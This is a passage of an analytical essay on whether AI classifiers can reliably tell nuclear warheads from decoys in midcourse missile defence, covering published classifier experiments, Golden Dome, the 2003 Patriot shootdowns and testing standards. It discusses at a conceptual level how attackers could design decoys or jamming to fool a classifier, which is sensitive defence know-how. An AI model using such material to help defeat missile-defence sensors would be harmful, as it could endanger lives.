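Wang's network classifies a recording in about 1.2 milliseconds, so it could process 1,000 objects in little more than a second. Collecting the data takes much longer. The network uses 80 seconds of observation, but GMD's kill vehicle detects the objects only about a minute before impact.

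### What recent experiments have measured

Wang and colleagues simulated eight classes of object. Three were cones of different designs, each wobbling so that its axis traced a cone. The other five were tumbling objects, made up of the same three cone designs plus a cylinder and a six-sided prism. They did not label any of the classes as warheads or decoys. Their network identified the correct class 86.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 83.1 percent for the best rival method.

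They then added random noise to the test recordings. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels (dB), the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and each further 10 dB multiplies that power ratio by ten.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Typical error, as a share of the signal | Wang's network | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0% | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| 30 dB | 3% | 82.8% | 75.6% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 77.2% | 66.8% |
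| 10 dB | 32% | 68.8% | 56.6% |

The researchers trained the network only on clean recordings, so training it on noisy ones too might have improved these scores. The drop still shows how much accuracy a network can lose when its sensor performs worse than the one that recorded its training data, as happened to the overheated sensor in IFT-1A.

The test used 12 viewing paths that were absent from the training data, but no new types of object. Each class also had the same four angles and two speeds of wobble or tumbling in training and testing. The network may also have learned partly to recognise paint instead of motion. All three coning classes had the same grey paint, which none of the tumbling classes had, and paint affects how an object warms and cools. Testing the network on objects with their coatings swapped would show how much this mattered.

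Other recent experiments are further from the real task. *Classification and Recognition Method of Non-Cooperative Objects Based on Deep Learning* (2024) describes a network that used laser measurements to distinguish a spinning cube, cone and ellipsoid. It was right 100 percent of the time both in simulation and in a laboratory experiment, but a cube and a cone differ far more than a warhead and a good replica do. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports average precision and recall of about 93 percent for 12 classes of aircraft, using simulated radar data with weak signals and strong jamming. Precision is the share of the network's identifications of a class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class it finds.

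All these scores measure how well a network sorts objects into classes it was trained on, not how it would classify a new type of decoy. Even scores for the same kind of task can be hard to compare. *Assessing the Reliability of Micro-Doppler Spectrogram Classification from the DIAT-μSAT JPEG Archive* reports this problem in radar studies of drones and birds, which use different sensors, classes and ways of dividing the data. A better test for missile defence would leave one type of decoy out of training, score the network on that type, and repeat for every type available.

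Studies also make different assumptions about how decoys move. *Classification of Space Objects* assumes that warheads cone while decoys and debris tumble. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, published in 2022, assumes that warheads and decoys both cone and only debris tumbles. A network that had learned to treat coning as the sign of a warhead could mistake every decoy in the second study for one. It could be highly accurate in the first kind of simulation because it had learned the researchers' assumption, even if an enemy's decoys moved differently. The Army Science Board expected good replicas to copy a warhead's wobble, so it would be safer for a defence to assume that they cone.

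### The claim that AI outperforms older systems

Rahman (2025) makes the strongest recent claim for AI in *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence*, published in the Journal of Defence Studies, concluding that defences with AI "significantly outperform" traditional ones. The evidence is a set of simulations whose results depend on numbers that Rahman chose beforehand.

In one simulation, 100 missiles attack each type of defence at once. Each missile has an 80 percent chance of being stopped by the defence with AI and a 50 percent chance of being stopped by the older one. Rahman assumed these rates because he expected AI to respond faster and adapt better. The defence with AI stopped 70 missiles and the older one stopped 55. Over many runs, the averages would approach 80 and 50, the figures he put in. This run understated the advantage he had assumed, and an 80 percent success rate would produce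 70 or fewer interceptions only about 1 percent of the time.

Rahman also compared detection times, false positives and interception rates using t-tests, which estimate how easily chance could produce a difference between two averages. The probabilities were extremely small, but they are not evidence about real defences because the data were generated from assumptions. Random numbers drawn from two distributions with different averages will always show a significant difference if the sample is large enough. Rahman also assumes a false-positive rate of 50 percent for the AI system and 15 percent for the older system, on the grounds that a more sensitive system raises more alarms, but then reports a much lower rate for the AI system.

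None of the scenarios includes decoys. The missiles travel at about 2 km per second from launch sites no more than 500 km away, much slower and closer than GMD's targets. The simulations therefore support only the claim that a defence with a higher interception rate will stop more missiles. They provide no evidence that AI raises the rate. Rahman expects decoys and jamming to remain serious problems for defences that use AI.

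He also says that AI systems improve continually by learning from new data. But a classifier can learn the difference between warheads and decoys only from examples labeled as one or the other, and sensor data from an attack would not come with those labels.

### Testing Parnas's inference

Parnas doubted that programmers could automate a task with no human experts. Learned systems have since automated such tasks in other fields. For example, no biochemist can simply read the folded shape of a protein from the sequence of smaller molecules in its chain. DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shape from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already measured. In a 2020 competition, the organisers tested it on proteins whose measured structures the entrants had not seen, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

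Even if no human can reliably tell warheads from decoys, a program might still be able to. Parnas's inference from what humans can't do to what programs can't do holds only for programs that copy experts' rules. AlphaFold's designers needed ground truth rather than experts' rules, and they had a lot of it.

Discrimination lacks some of the conditions that made AlphaFold possible. A laboratory can often check a prediction by measuring the protein, and nobody designs natural proteins to deceive the program. Even so, AlphaFold tends to do worse on proteins with few known relatives. A secret decoy may resemble nothing in a classifier's training data, possibly by design. Parnas's other objection, that the defence would not know the characteristics of the enemy's decoys, therefore applies to learned systems too.

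### Where ground truth could come from

Simulation is the cheapest source of training data. A computer can produce millions of recordings, label every one correctly, and vary the weight, paint and motion of each object. But a classifier that trains on a simulation also learns the simulation's errors. If engineers had trained one on the Optical Signature Code in the 1980s, it would have learned from infrared signals that real objects did not produce. Someone also has to decide what the enemy's decoys will do, as the disagreement over coning shows. Programmers who use simulated data therefore still need a form of the expertise that Parnas thought was missing. They need someone who can predict how an enemy will build a decoy, rather than someone who can recognise one.

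Flight tests provide real measurements of objects whose identity the tester knows, but they are too expensive to supply most of the training data. Wang's network trained on 448 recordings of each class. At $200 million per GMD intercept test, with one mock warhead per test, 448 warhead recordings would cost about $90 billion. Flights that only collect sensor data should be cheaper, and one flight can release many decoys and supply recordings from several sensors. However, a classifier learns less about balloons in general from ten recordings of one balloon than from one recording each of ten different balloons.

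If the Missile Defense Agency can locate the old measurements from the MSX satellite and earlier experiments, they could also help train classifiers and check simulations, because engineers knew what the observed objects were.

American engineers have built many countermeasures of their own. CSIS's list includes a re-entry vehicle with a reduced radar echo and a "pyro" decoy meant to obscure the warhead inside the atmosphere. Data from such devices could make a classifier's training set more varied and realistic than simulation alone. But the devices would still reflect American ideas, materials and manufacturing. A classifier trained on them might do well against an enemy who made similar choices, but nobody could be sure how well it would do against others.

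Intelligence is the only source of data on the enemy's own objects. Radars and infrared sensors can observe foreign flight tests, but the recordings are unlabelled. A program could group similar objects without identifying which group contained the warhead. An observer who tracked the objects to re-entry, when light decoys fall behind, might be able to label some of them afterwards. This would not identify a heavy decoy, and it would provide no data on a balloon that the enemy had tested only indoors. A spy or a captured device might reveal such a balloon, but the defence would have to trust that the enemy had not changed the design since.

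Wars with conventional missiles can provide data too. Defenders may see the same type of missile many times, recover the wreckage and correct their software between attacks, but they could not count on being able to do this after a nuclear attack.

These sources can be used to train a classifier to recognise known objects, and perhaps modest variations on them. No amount of data from other objects can guarantee that it will tell secret decoys from warheads. Its performance depends on whether those decoys differ from warheads in ways it has learned, and testers can measure that only with decoys that resemble the enemy's.

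### Unfamiliar objects and overconfidence

The probabilities from softmax always add up to 100 percent, even if the object belongs to none of the classes. A network with classes for warheads, cone-shaped decoys and debris has to divide its probability among those three even if the object is a balloon. It can give one of them a high probability because the others fit even worse.

A network can also be more confident about an object unlike anything in its training data, even though that unfamiliarity is a good reason for doubt. The scores are simple weighted sums of the features, so features far outside the normal range can produce very large scores. In a network with two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88 and 12 percent. If the features are three times as strong and the scores rise to 6 and 0, the first probability becomes 99.8 percent.

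A classifier's probabilities can be wrong even for familiar objects if the ratio of warheads to decoys differs from that in its training data. If a network trained on equal numbers of each gives an object a 90 percent chance of being a warhead, the correct figure in a cloud of one warhead and 20 decoys is 31 percent. A defence that can estimate the number of decoys can make this correction with Bayes' rule, but no such formula can correct for decoys whose appearance the defence does not know.

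Researchers call the problem of unfamiliar classes open-set recognition. The usual remedy is to let the program label an object "unknown" if it fits no class well. Some methods train the program on artificial examples of unknown objects, but *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) warns that these may not represent real ones. Most recent methods instead describe the known classes more precisely and reject whatever falls outside them.

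Labelling an unfamiliar object "unknown" is better than confidently misidentifying it, but the defence must still decide whether to fire. If a missile releases 21 unfamiliar balloons, one of them with a warhead inside, the program may correctly label them all unknown. GMD does not have enough interceptors to shoot at them all, and ignoring them would let the warhead through. The label is most useful when few objects are unknown, or when there is time to observe them with another sensor.

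### An opponent who designs against the classifier

An attacker can do more damage than noise or changes in the mixture by deliberately looking for decoys that the classifier will mistake for warheads, or for a disguise that makes it reject the warhead. One measure of the attacker's progress is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For two bell curves with equal spread, it is K²/8, so reducing K from 4 to 1 reduces the distance from 2 to 0.125. Unlike K, it also reflects differences in spread. An attacker can adjust a decoy's weight, paint and motion to make this distance as small as possible.

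An attacker doesn't need a copy of the defence's software to defeat a classifier. Physics determines which differences between warheads and decoys the sensors can measure, so an attacker who removes those differences defeats any program that relies on them. A copy of the classifier would still be useful, because the attacker could look for its particular mistakes and exploit them with a smaller and cheaper change.

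A jammer can also deceive a radar by sending back a signal that imitates the echo of a real object. *Recognition of Micro-Motion Jamming Based on Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Network* describes a newer method that adds the Doppler pattern of a false object's motion. A classifier that identifies warheads by their wobble could then mistake the jammer's signal for a warhead. A jammer is more complicated than an empty balloon because it has to carry electronics and power and respond to the radar's signal.

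Researchers have measured the effect of some remedies, though mostly on other tasks. *JointHRRP-Net* separates the target's radar signal from jamming before it tries to identify the target. On simulated aircraft, it scored more than 7 percentage points higher than the best competing method. *Motion characteristics based target maneuver detection* (2025) is closer to missile defence. It uses a statistical test to distinguish real objects from deceptive false targets in midcourse, and includes a way to control the false-alarm rate. Its reported results come from numerical simulations.

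More varied training can also help. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) compares a neural network with a standard method for detecting groups of objects by radar. The network did worse than the standard method when trained only on basic examples, but clearly better overall after the researchers added distorted signals, empty recordings and other difficult examples. The standard method still detected more of the faintest echoes, and both methods remained fairly weak on some of the distorted signals, even though the training data included that kind of distortion. The experiment tested detection, not telling warheads from decoys, but it suggests that a defence should keep an older method running alongside a network to check it.

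These remedies make a classifier more reliable when its designers can anticipate the type of distortion, jamming or object it will face. No published results show how well they work on a real enemy decoy.

### Where stronger AI could help

More capable AI could be useful before it can identify every decoy. For example, it might help match infrared dots to radar echoes. With 20 objects, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible ways to pair them. Existing algorithms can find the best match without trying them all if they have a good estimate of how well each pair fits. A learned program might improve that estimate by comparing motion and changes in brightness as well as position. It could also keep several possible matches until later measurements ruled some out, instead of committing early to one that may be wrong.

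AI could also help decide where to point the sensors. Another measurement is most useful when it could change the decision to fire, and of little use for an object that is almost certainly debris or that the defence will shoot at anyway. A good scheduling program would estimate how useful a measurement from each sensor would be for each object, and update those estimates after every reading. The benefit depends on the time available. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) points out that orbiting interceptors that attack early in midcourse would leave less time to observe the objects than a ground-based system has. Better software could make good use of a short observation, but it could not make up for the missing readings.

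Perhaps the most valuable use would be to invent decoys for tests. A program could search through shapes, weights, coatings and motions for a decoy that fits on a missile and fools the current classifier. Engineers would add these designs to the training data, retrain the classifier and search again. In simulation, this could produce thousands of difficult cases with known answers and expose weaknesses that human designers had missed.

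The search would be only as good as the physics in the simulation. A program might find a decoy that fools the classifier only because of an error in the simulation, and miss one that would work in space. Engineers would have to build some of the designs and fly them past real sensors, preferably without telling the classifier's developers what they had built. AI could also help by comparing old flight recordings with the simulation's predictions and looking for the causes of the differences. But an attacker could use the same kind of program to design real decoys, and would need to find only one that worked.

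## What delegating the choice to AI would mean

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence of the United States against missiles of every kind, from any country. The resulting programme, Golden Dome, would link existing systems such as GMD and Patriot to new sensors and to interceptors in orbit. Its officials expect machines to make many of the decisions, so Parnas's doubt about SDI applies to it too.

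### What officials have proposed

By 2028, Golden Dome is supposed to protect against an attack by a smaller nuclear state or a surprise strike on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Newer technology, including directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than GMD with some Patriot and THAAD batteries added. If so, it would have the same difficulty with decoys as GMD.

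Officials mostly describe AI as part of the command system. *Written Statement ASD Berkowitz*, the testimony to Congress by Assistant Secretary of Defense Marc Berkowitz, describes an AI-enabled system that would manage all the sensors and weapons. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, wants a "layered, integrated, and automated" shield (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Pentagon slides from August 2025 mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that officials did not explain what it would do. One person who attended the briefing said the Pentagon wants it because an attack by Russia or China could involve hundreds of missiles, and software can sort through them much faster than people can.

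Golden Dome's best-known test took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat system had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" the incoming threats. Defense Daily's *Guetlein* (2026) identifies those threats as drones and cruise missiles, which fly inside the atmosphere and are not surrounded by balloon decoys. The test may be good evidence that the command system can handle many targets at once, but it provides no evidence about telling warheads from decoys in space. Hegseth's announcement also left unclear whether people approved each shot. Guetlein mentioned an earlier test, in autumn 2025, that hit its target, but would not describe it. He plans a more complex test in 2027.

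### Speed and discrimination are different problems

A command system has to combine data from many sensors, assign interceptors to objects, and estimate which objects are warheads. Faster computers clearly help with the first two tasks. Assigning interceptors, for instance, is a mathematical problem with a best answer, given the probabilities that each object is a warhead and that each interceptor will hit.

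Even a perfect solution to the assignment problem can weaken the defence if those probabilities are wrong. Suppose the defence has four interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and there are two objects, one of which is the warhead. If the software gives object A a 90 percent chance of being the warhead, the best plan is to fire three interceptors at A and one at B. According to the software's figures, this stops the warhead 97 percent of the time. But if the two objects are actually equally likely to be the warhead, the plan stops it only 90 percent of the time, while firing two interceptors at each object would stop it 96 percent of the time.

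None of these officials has publicly claimed that AI will reliably tell warheads from decoys. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), Guetlein lists decoys among the threats and says the technology Golden Dome needs already exists. The statement does not mention AI or explain how the defence would identify a warhead.

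The official document that comes closest to describing such delegation is a September 2026 request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. The unit asked companies for AI software to combine radar, satellite and intelligence data on missile and space threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) quotes the unit as saying that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". The unit wants the new software to show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It also wants a confidence score attached to each alert, whether the alert goes to an analyst or straight to another machine.

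Industry has been bolder about using AI. In Osborn's *Industry Pursues AI for Golden Dome Homeland Defense* (2025), the chief technology officer of the arms company Elbit America says that separating real targets from decoys is the hard part and a job for AI. The article gives no test results and is part of a series that Elbit America sponsored.

### Three ways to divide the decision

People can keep some control over a defence that uses AI in at least three ways, and the time available affects each differently.

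Software can choose the targets while people authorise firing, an arrangement often called "human in the loop". GMD already works roughly like this, and its soldiers usually have time to decide whether to launch. In the National Research Council's example of a missile from the Middle East, the first interceptor launches 190 seconds after the missile, and the second 336 seconds later. If satellites report the missile's launch within a minute, people and computers have about two minutes before the first shot.

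That is enough time to approve an attack on a missile but not to approve each object. If ten missiles each release a warhead and 20 decoys, a crew that wanted to review all 210 objects between the first and second shots would have 1.6 seconds for each.

Alternatively, software can choose and fire while people watch and can stop it, an arrangement engineers call "human on the loop". Dan Wald, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told Defense One that this could cut the people needed for a firing decision from a dozen to two. His company is promoting an orbiting defence that would depend on fast decisions. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further, arguing in Sherman's *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025) that the command system must decide without human input.

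Guetlein has proposed moving between these arrangements. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, quote him as saying that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. They support Golden Dome but ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, and what would happen if an enemy learned what triggers the change. A surprise strike on the country's leaders makes the problem harder because it begins in peacetime, when the system would be in its slowest setting, and the people with authority to change the setting might be the targets.

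People could also keep the power to overrule individual choices, for example by telling the defence to attack object 12 instead of object 7. During midcourse, a crew could do this for a few objects, either before the interceptor launches or while it is in flight. They could no longer do it once the kill vehicle is too close to change targets.

### What a supervisor could check

All three arrangements assume that people can contribute something the software lacks. If people cannot tell the objects apart, approving the software's choice does not make it more likely to be right, and overruling it may do harm. At a K-factor of 3, a program picks the warhead from among 20 decoys 84 percent of the time, as calculated earlier. If a supervisor overrules it at random in one case out of ten and guesses another object, the success rate falls to 76 percent. Overruling helps only if, when supervisors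 step in, they pick the warhead more often than the program would have.

A supervisor can still check many things without recognising a warhead. A crew could notice that a sensor was overheating, as one did in the 1997 flight test, or that the radar had counted 12 objects and the infrared telescope nine. It could confirm that the missile was heading for the United States, not launching a satellite. It could also track how many interceptors were left and order a second look when the software gave two objects nearly equal scores. These checks can catch a broken system or a false alarm about an attack, but they cannot expose a good decoy.

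Much of the human judgment would therefore have to come beforehand, when officials write the rules. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that software in space systems already acts in milliseconds on rules that people wrote months earlier, before anyone accountable can reconstruct what happened. Gopalaswamy and Dant think written rules can work, and point to Israel's civil-defence command, which warns the public of incoming rockets within seconds and without a person in the chain. But Israel has tested its rules against thousands of real launches, and a false warning sends people to a shelter for a few minutes. A defence against nuclear missiles has no such record, and its mistakes would do far more harm.

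### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The clearest evidence on how people supervise an automated missile defence comes from the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the jet, based on its flight path, as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

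On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic. This suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had expected, but in Iraq Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If every flight had passed a Patriot radar and the software had mistaken just one in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. As with decoys, a low error rate is not enough when harmless objects vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

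John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. They lose concentration and skill, and when a poorly trained crew is nominally in control, the system is fully automatic in practice. Two shootdowns are too few to show how often this happens, and the missing identification signal and poor communications also contributed, but they do show that people who can stop the system from firing may not do so.

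A crew supervising discrimination in space would be in a weaker position than the Patriot crews. Flight plans, radio calls and a few more seconds of radar data could have shown that the Tornado was friendly, but no equivalent evidence would identify a balloon. However, Patriot's false alarms killed three allied airmen, while GMD's would usually waste interceptors. Hawley's evidence is a reason to doubt that supervision would correct the software's mistakes, but it does not by itself justify making the software less likely to fire.

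### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

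GMD probably counts as semi-autonomous, because soldiers select a missile and the kill vehicle chooses only among the objects that came from it. An orbiting interceptor that attacked any launch its software classified as hostile would be autonomous. Senior officials would have to review such a weapon before development and again before it entered service. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that protect bases, ships and vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks, but these exemptions are for local defence, and a national missile defence seems unlikely to qualify. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

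The directive's testing requirement may matter more than its wording on human judgment. Developers have to show that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has found that missile-defence tests and simulations cover too few realistic countermeasures, so an autonomous version of GMD would have difficulty meeting this requirement if it were read strictly. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, and officials decide how much testing is enough. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) reports that Hegseth has moved to limit the testing office, which would leave fewer independent people to judge whether the testing is sufficient.

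### What each kind of error costs

A wasted interceptor costs far less than a lost city. Four GMD interceptors cost about $280 million. If a nuclear explosion in a city did $1 trillion of damage, a figure that leaves out most of the harm, it would be worth firing four interceptors at any object with more than a 0.03 percent chance of being the warhead. On cost alone, the defence should shoot at nearly every object, and it holds back only because its stock of interceptors is limited.

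This favours software that rarely dismisses an object as harmless, and makes false alarms tolerable when the attack is small. False alarms are more serious if the software is wrong about whether there is an attack. If it misclassified a satellite launch as a missile launch, an orbiting interceptor would destroy another country's rocket, possibly during a crisis.

Leaders might also trust a defence more than its performance justifies. Suppose a president believes that the system stops each warhead 95 percent of the time, but the true figure is 70 percent. If ten warheads are fired and errors are independent, the president would expect a 60 percent chance that none gets through, when the real chance is under 3 percent. This mistake might lead the president to refuse a compromise or order an attack. Confidence scores from an AI system could make the problem worse if they look precise but nobody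 has tested them.

An enemy may also react to a defence that does not work. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that other countries plan for what the system might one day be able to do, and so build more warheads and new kinds of missile. They cite Vladimir Putin's announcement of new weapons in 2018, which he presented as a response to the American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited missile defences. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that an attacker who cannot be confident of success is less likely to attack. Both effects are plausible, since doubt may discourage a government from launching this week but encourage it to buy more missiles over the next ten years.

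The public is unlikely to find out how well the system performs. Guetlein says secrecy is needed to protect Golden Dome from adversaries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. That concern is reasonable, because an enemy could use discrimination scores to choose its decoys. But the Pentagon has also refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office, which estimated that a complete system would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, compared with Guetlein's figure of about $185 billion. The system can still be tested properly in secret if someone independent has access to the results.

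### What evidence would justify delegation

A convincing test would use decoys that the software's developers had never seen. An independent team would design them within the weight and volume that a real missile could carry, fly them past the defence's own sensors, and keep secret which object was which until the software had given its final answers. JASON, the scientific advisory group, made a similar recommendation to the Missile Defense Agency after its 2010 study. The team would also need to be free to disguise the warhead, because anti-simulation depends on it.

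Releasing many decoys on each flight would save money, but the results would be less informative than the same number of independent trials. Objects on one flight share the same sensors, sunlight and designers, so the software's errors on them tend to be correlated. With n objects in total, m on each flight and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same flight, the results are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials. If ρ is 0.5, ten flights with 20 objects each give 200 objects but the equivalent of only about 19 independent trials, fewer than the 29 error-free trials needed for even the 90 percent standard described earlier. More flights and more varied designs would help much more than extra copies of the same balloon.

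The software's probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that about 20 percent of the objects it gives a 20 percent chance of being a warhead should be warheads. Calibration matters most for the objects the defence plans to ignore. Suppose a missile releases exactly one warhead, and the software dismisses 20 objects because each has only a 1 percent chance of being it. The chance that the warhead is among them is then 20 percent. To keep this risk to 5 percent, the 20 objects must have an average probability of 0.25 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the true rate for objects with scores that low was no higher, testers would have to see about 1,200 independent ones and find no warhead among them.

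Flight tests cannot reach those numbers, so most of the evidence on calibration would have to come from simulation, with enough flights to show that the simulation can be trusted. A confidence score that has not been checked this way can rank objects but cannot be relied on as a probability. The requirements Military Times describes for the new threat-analysis software include speed, data volume and better accuracy than existing systems.

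Testers would also need to check whether the software labels most new types of object "unknown" without doing the same to ordinary debris. Officials should decide beforehand how the defence responds to an object with that label. An attacker might make everything look strange to force this response, so the tests should count how many interceptors the defence would then use up.

Delegation can also proceed in steps. Software could first run alongside the existing system on every test flight, recording its choices without anyone acting on them. If it did well, it could begin to dismiss familiar debris from missiles that the United States has often observed. This would save sensor time at little risk, as long as the software could detect unfamiliar debris. Letting it dismiss possible warheads would require the much larger body of evidence described above.

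### Whether to go ahead

The best argument for delegation is that people have no better alternative. GMD already leaves the final choice to a computer, so a new classifier only has to outperform the existing software. Even a modest gain could be valuable. In the earlier example of a missile with 20 decoys and 5 percent leakage, raising K from 3 to 3.5 would reduce the number of interceptors needed per missile from about 11 to just over six. GMD's 44 interceptors could then deal with nearly seven such missiles instead of four.

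The threat is growing too. The Atlantic Council article cites a Defense Intelligence Agency projection that North Korea will have 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035, which is more than the number of GMD interceptors. Its author thinks that advances in sensors, computing and AI, along with cheaper launches, have made a full shield far more feasible than it was in the 1980s. The argument is persuasive for tracking and communication. To deal with decoys, however, the article mostly proposes attacking missiles before they release them, which suggests that even supporters would prefer not to rely on telling warheads from decoys.

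By contrast, the gain in K is hypothetical, and no public evidence establishes it. If every interceptor uses the same classifier, a trick that fools it once will probably work for every missile in the salvo. Lamb and Grego add that automation would speed up crises and make mistakes more likely, particularly if the defence tries to hit missiles within minutes of launch.

These arguments support different limits on software for different decisions. Once people have decided to defend against a particular missile, there is a good case for letting software combine data, assign interceptors and choose among objects, because people would not do these things better. The case is much weaker for letting software decide by itself that an attack has begun, because human checks can be useful there and a mistake could start a war. Nothing in the public evidence would justify a leader in taking risks in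 the expectation that the software will work.

### Depending less on discrimination

An interceptor that carried several small kill vehicles could attack several objects, so the defence would not need to be as certain about each one. With five on each interceptor, GMD's 44 interceptors would have 220 shots. The defence would then have enough for the ten-missile attack in the earlier example at K = 3, which would require about 108 shots, but not at K = 2, which would require 327.

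The shots would also be less independent than those from separate interceptors. If the booster fails, all five kill vehicles are lost, and if the objects have drifted too far apart, one interceptor cannot reach them all. Smaller kill vehicles may have to carry smaller sensors. An attacker can respond by adding balloons, which are cheaper and far lighter than kill vehicles. Several kill vehicles per interceptor would therefore be most useful against debris and a few good decoys, and would give the defence some time against an opponent who is still learning to build better decoys.

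Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoy problem by attacking missiles during powered flight. The Space Force has agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to develop them. All 12 have passed ground tests, according to the Arms Control Association, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

*Space-based Missile Defense* examines Booz Allen Hamilton's Brilliant Swarms proposal, which would use 1,000 to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each. The study estimates that the kill vehicle would weigh about 30 kg without its fuel. A rocket that changes its speed by Δv has to start out e^(Δv/u) times as heavy as it finishes, where u is its exhaust speed. For a change of 4 km per second and an exhaust speed of 2.8 km per second, that ratio is 4.2, so the interceptor would weigh at least 125 kg, more than the entire proposed satellite. This figure excludes the kill vehicle's own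 fuel, the booster's casing and the rest of the satellite.

Modern solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and North Korea's Hwasong-18 appears to burn for less. If the defence needs one minute to detect the launch and work out the missile's path, an interceptor moving at 4 km per second can cover 480 km in the two minutes before the missile burns out. With 2,000 satellites spread evenly around the Earth, two or three would be within that distance on average. Ten missiles launched together from the same area would overwhelm them.

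An interceptor that hits the booster may also leave the warhead intact, and the warhead could then fall short of its target and perhaps explode in another country. Missiles that burn faster would leave the defence even less time. Pentagon studies have found that a missile could be designed to burn out in less than a minute, and many existing missiles can release their payload within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout. An attacker could also launch cheap boosters without warheads, and the defence would have to commit its interceptors before it could tell which boosters carried warheads.

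Interception during powered flight would also leave less time for human control than midcourse defence does. In the example above, a supervisor who took 30 seconds to approve a shot would reduce the interceptor's reach from 480 to 360 km, and the area it could cover by 44 percent. The average number of satellites within reach would fall from about 2.5 to 1.4. To restore that coverage, the programme would have to launch about 1,600 more satellites or let the software fire without waiting for approval.
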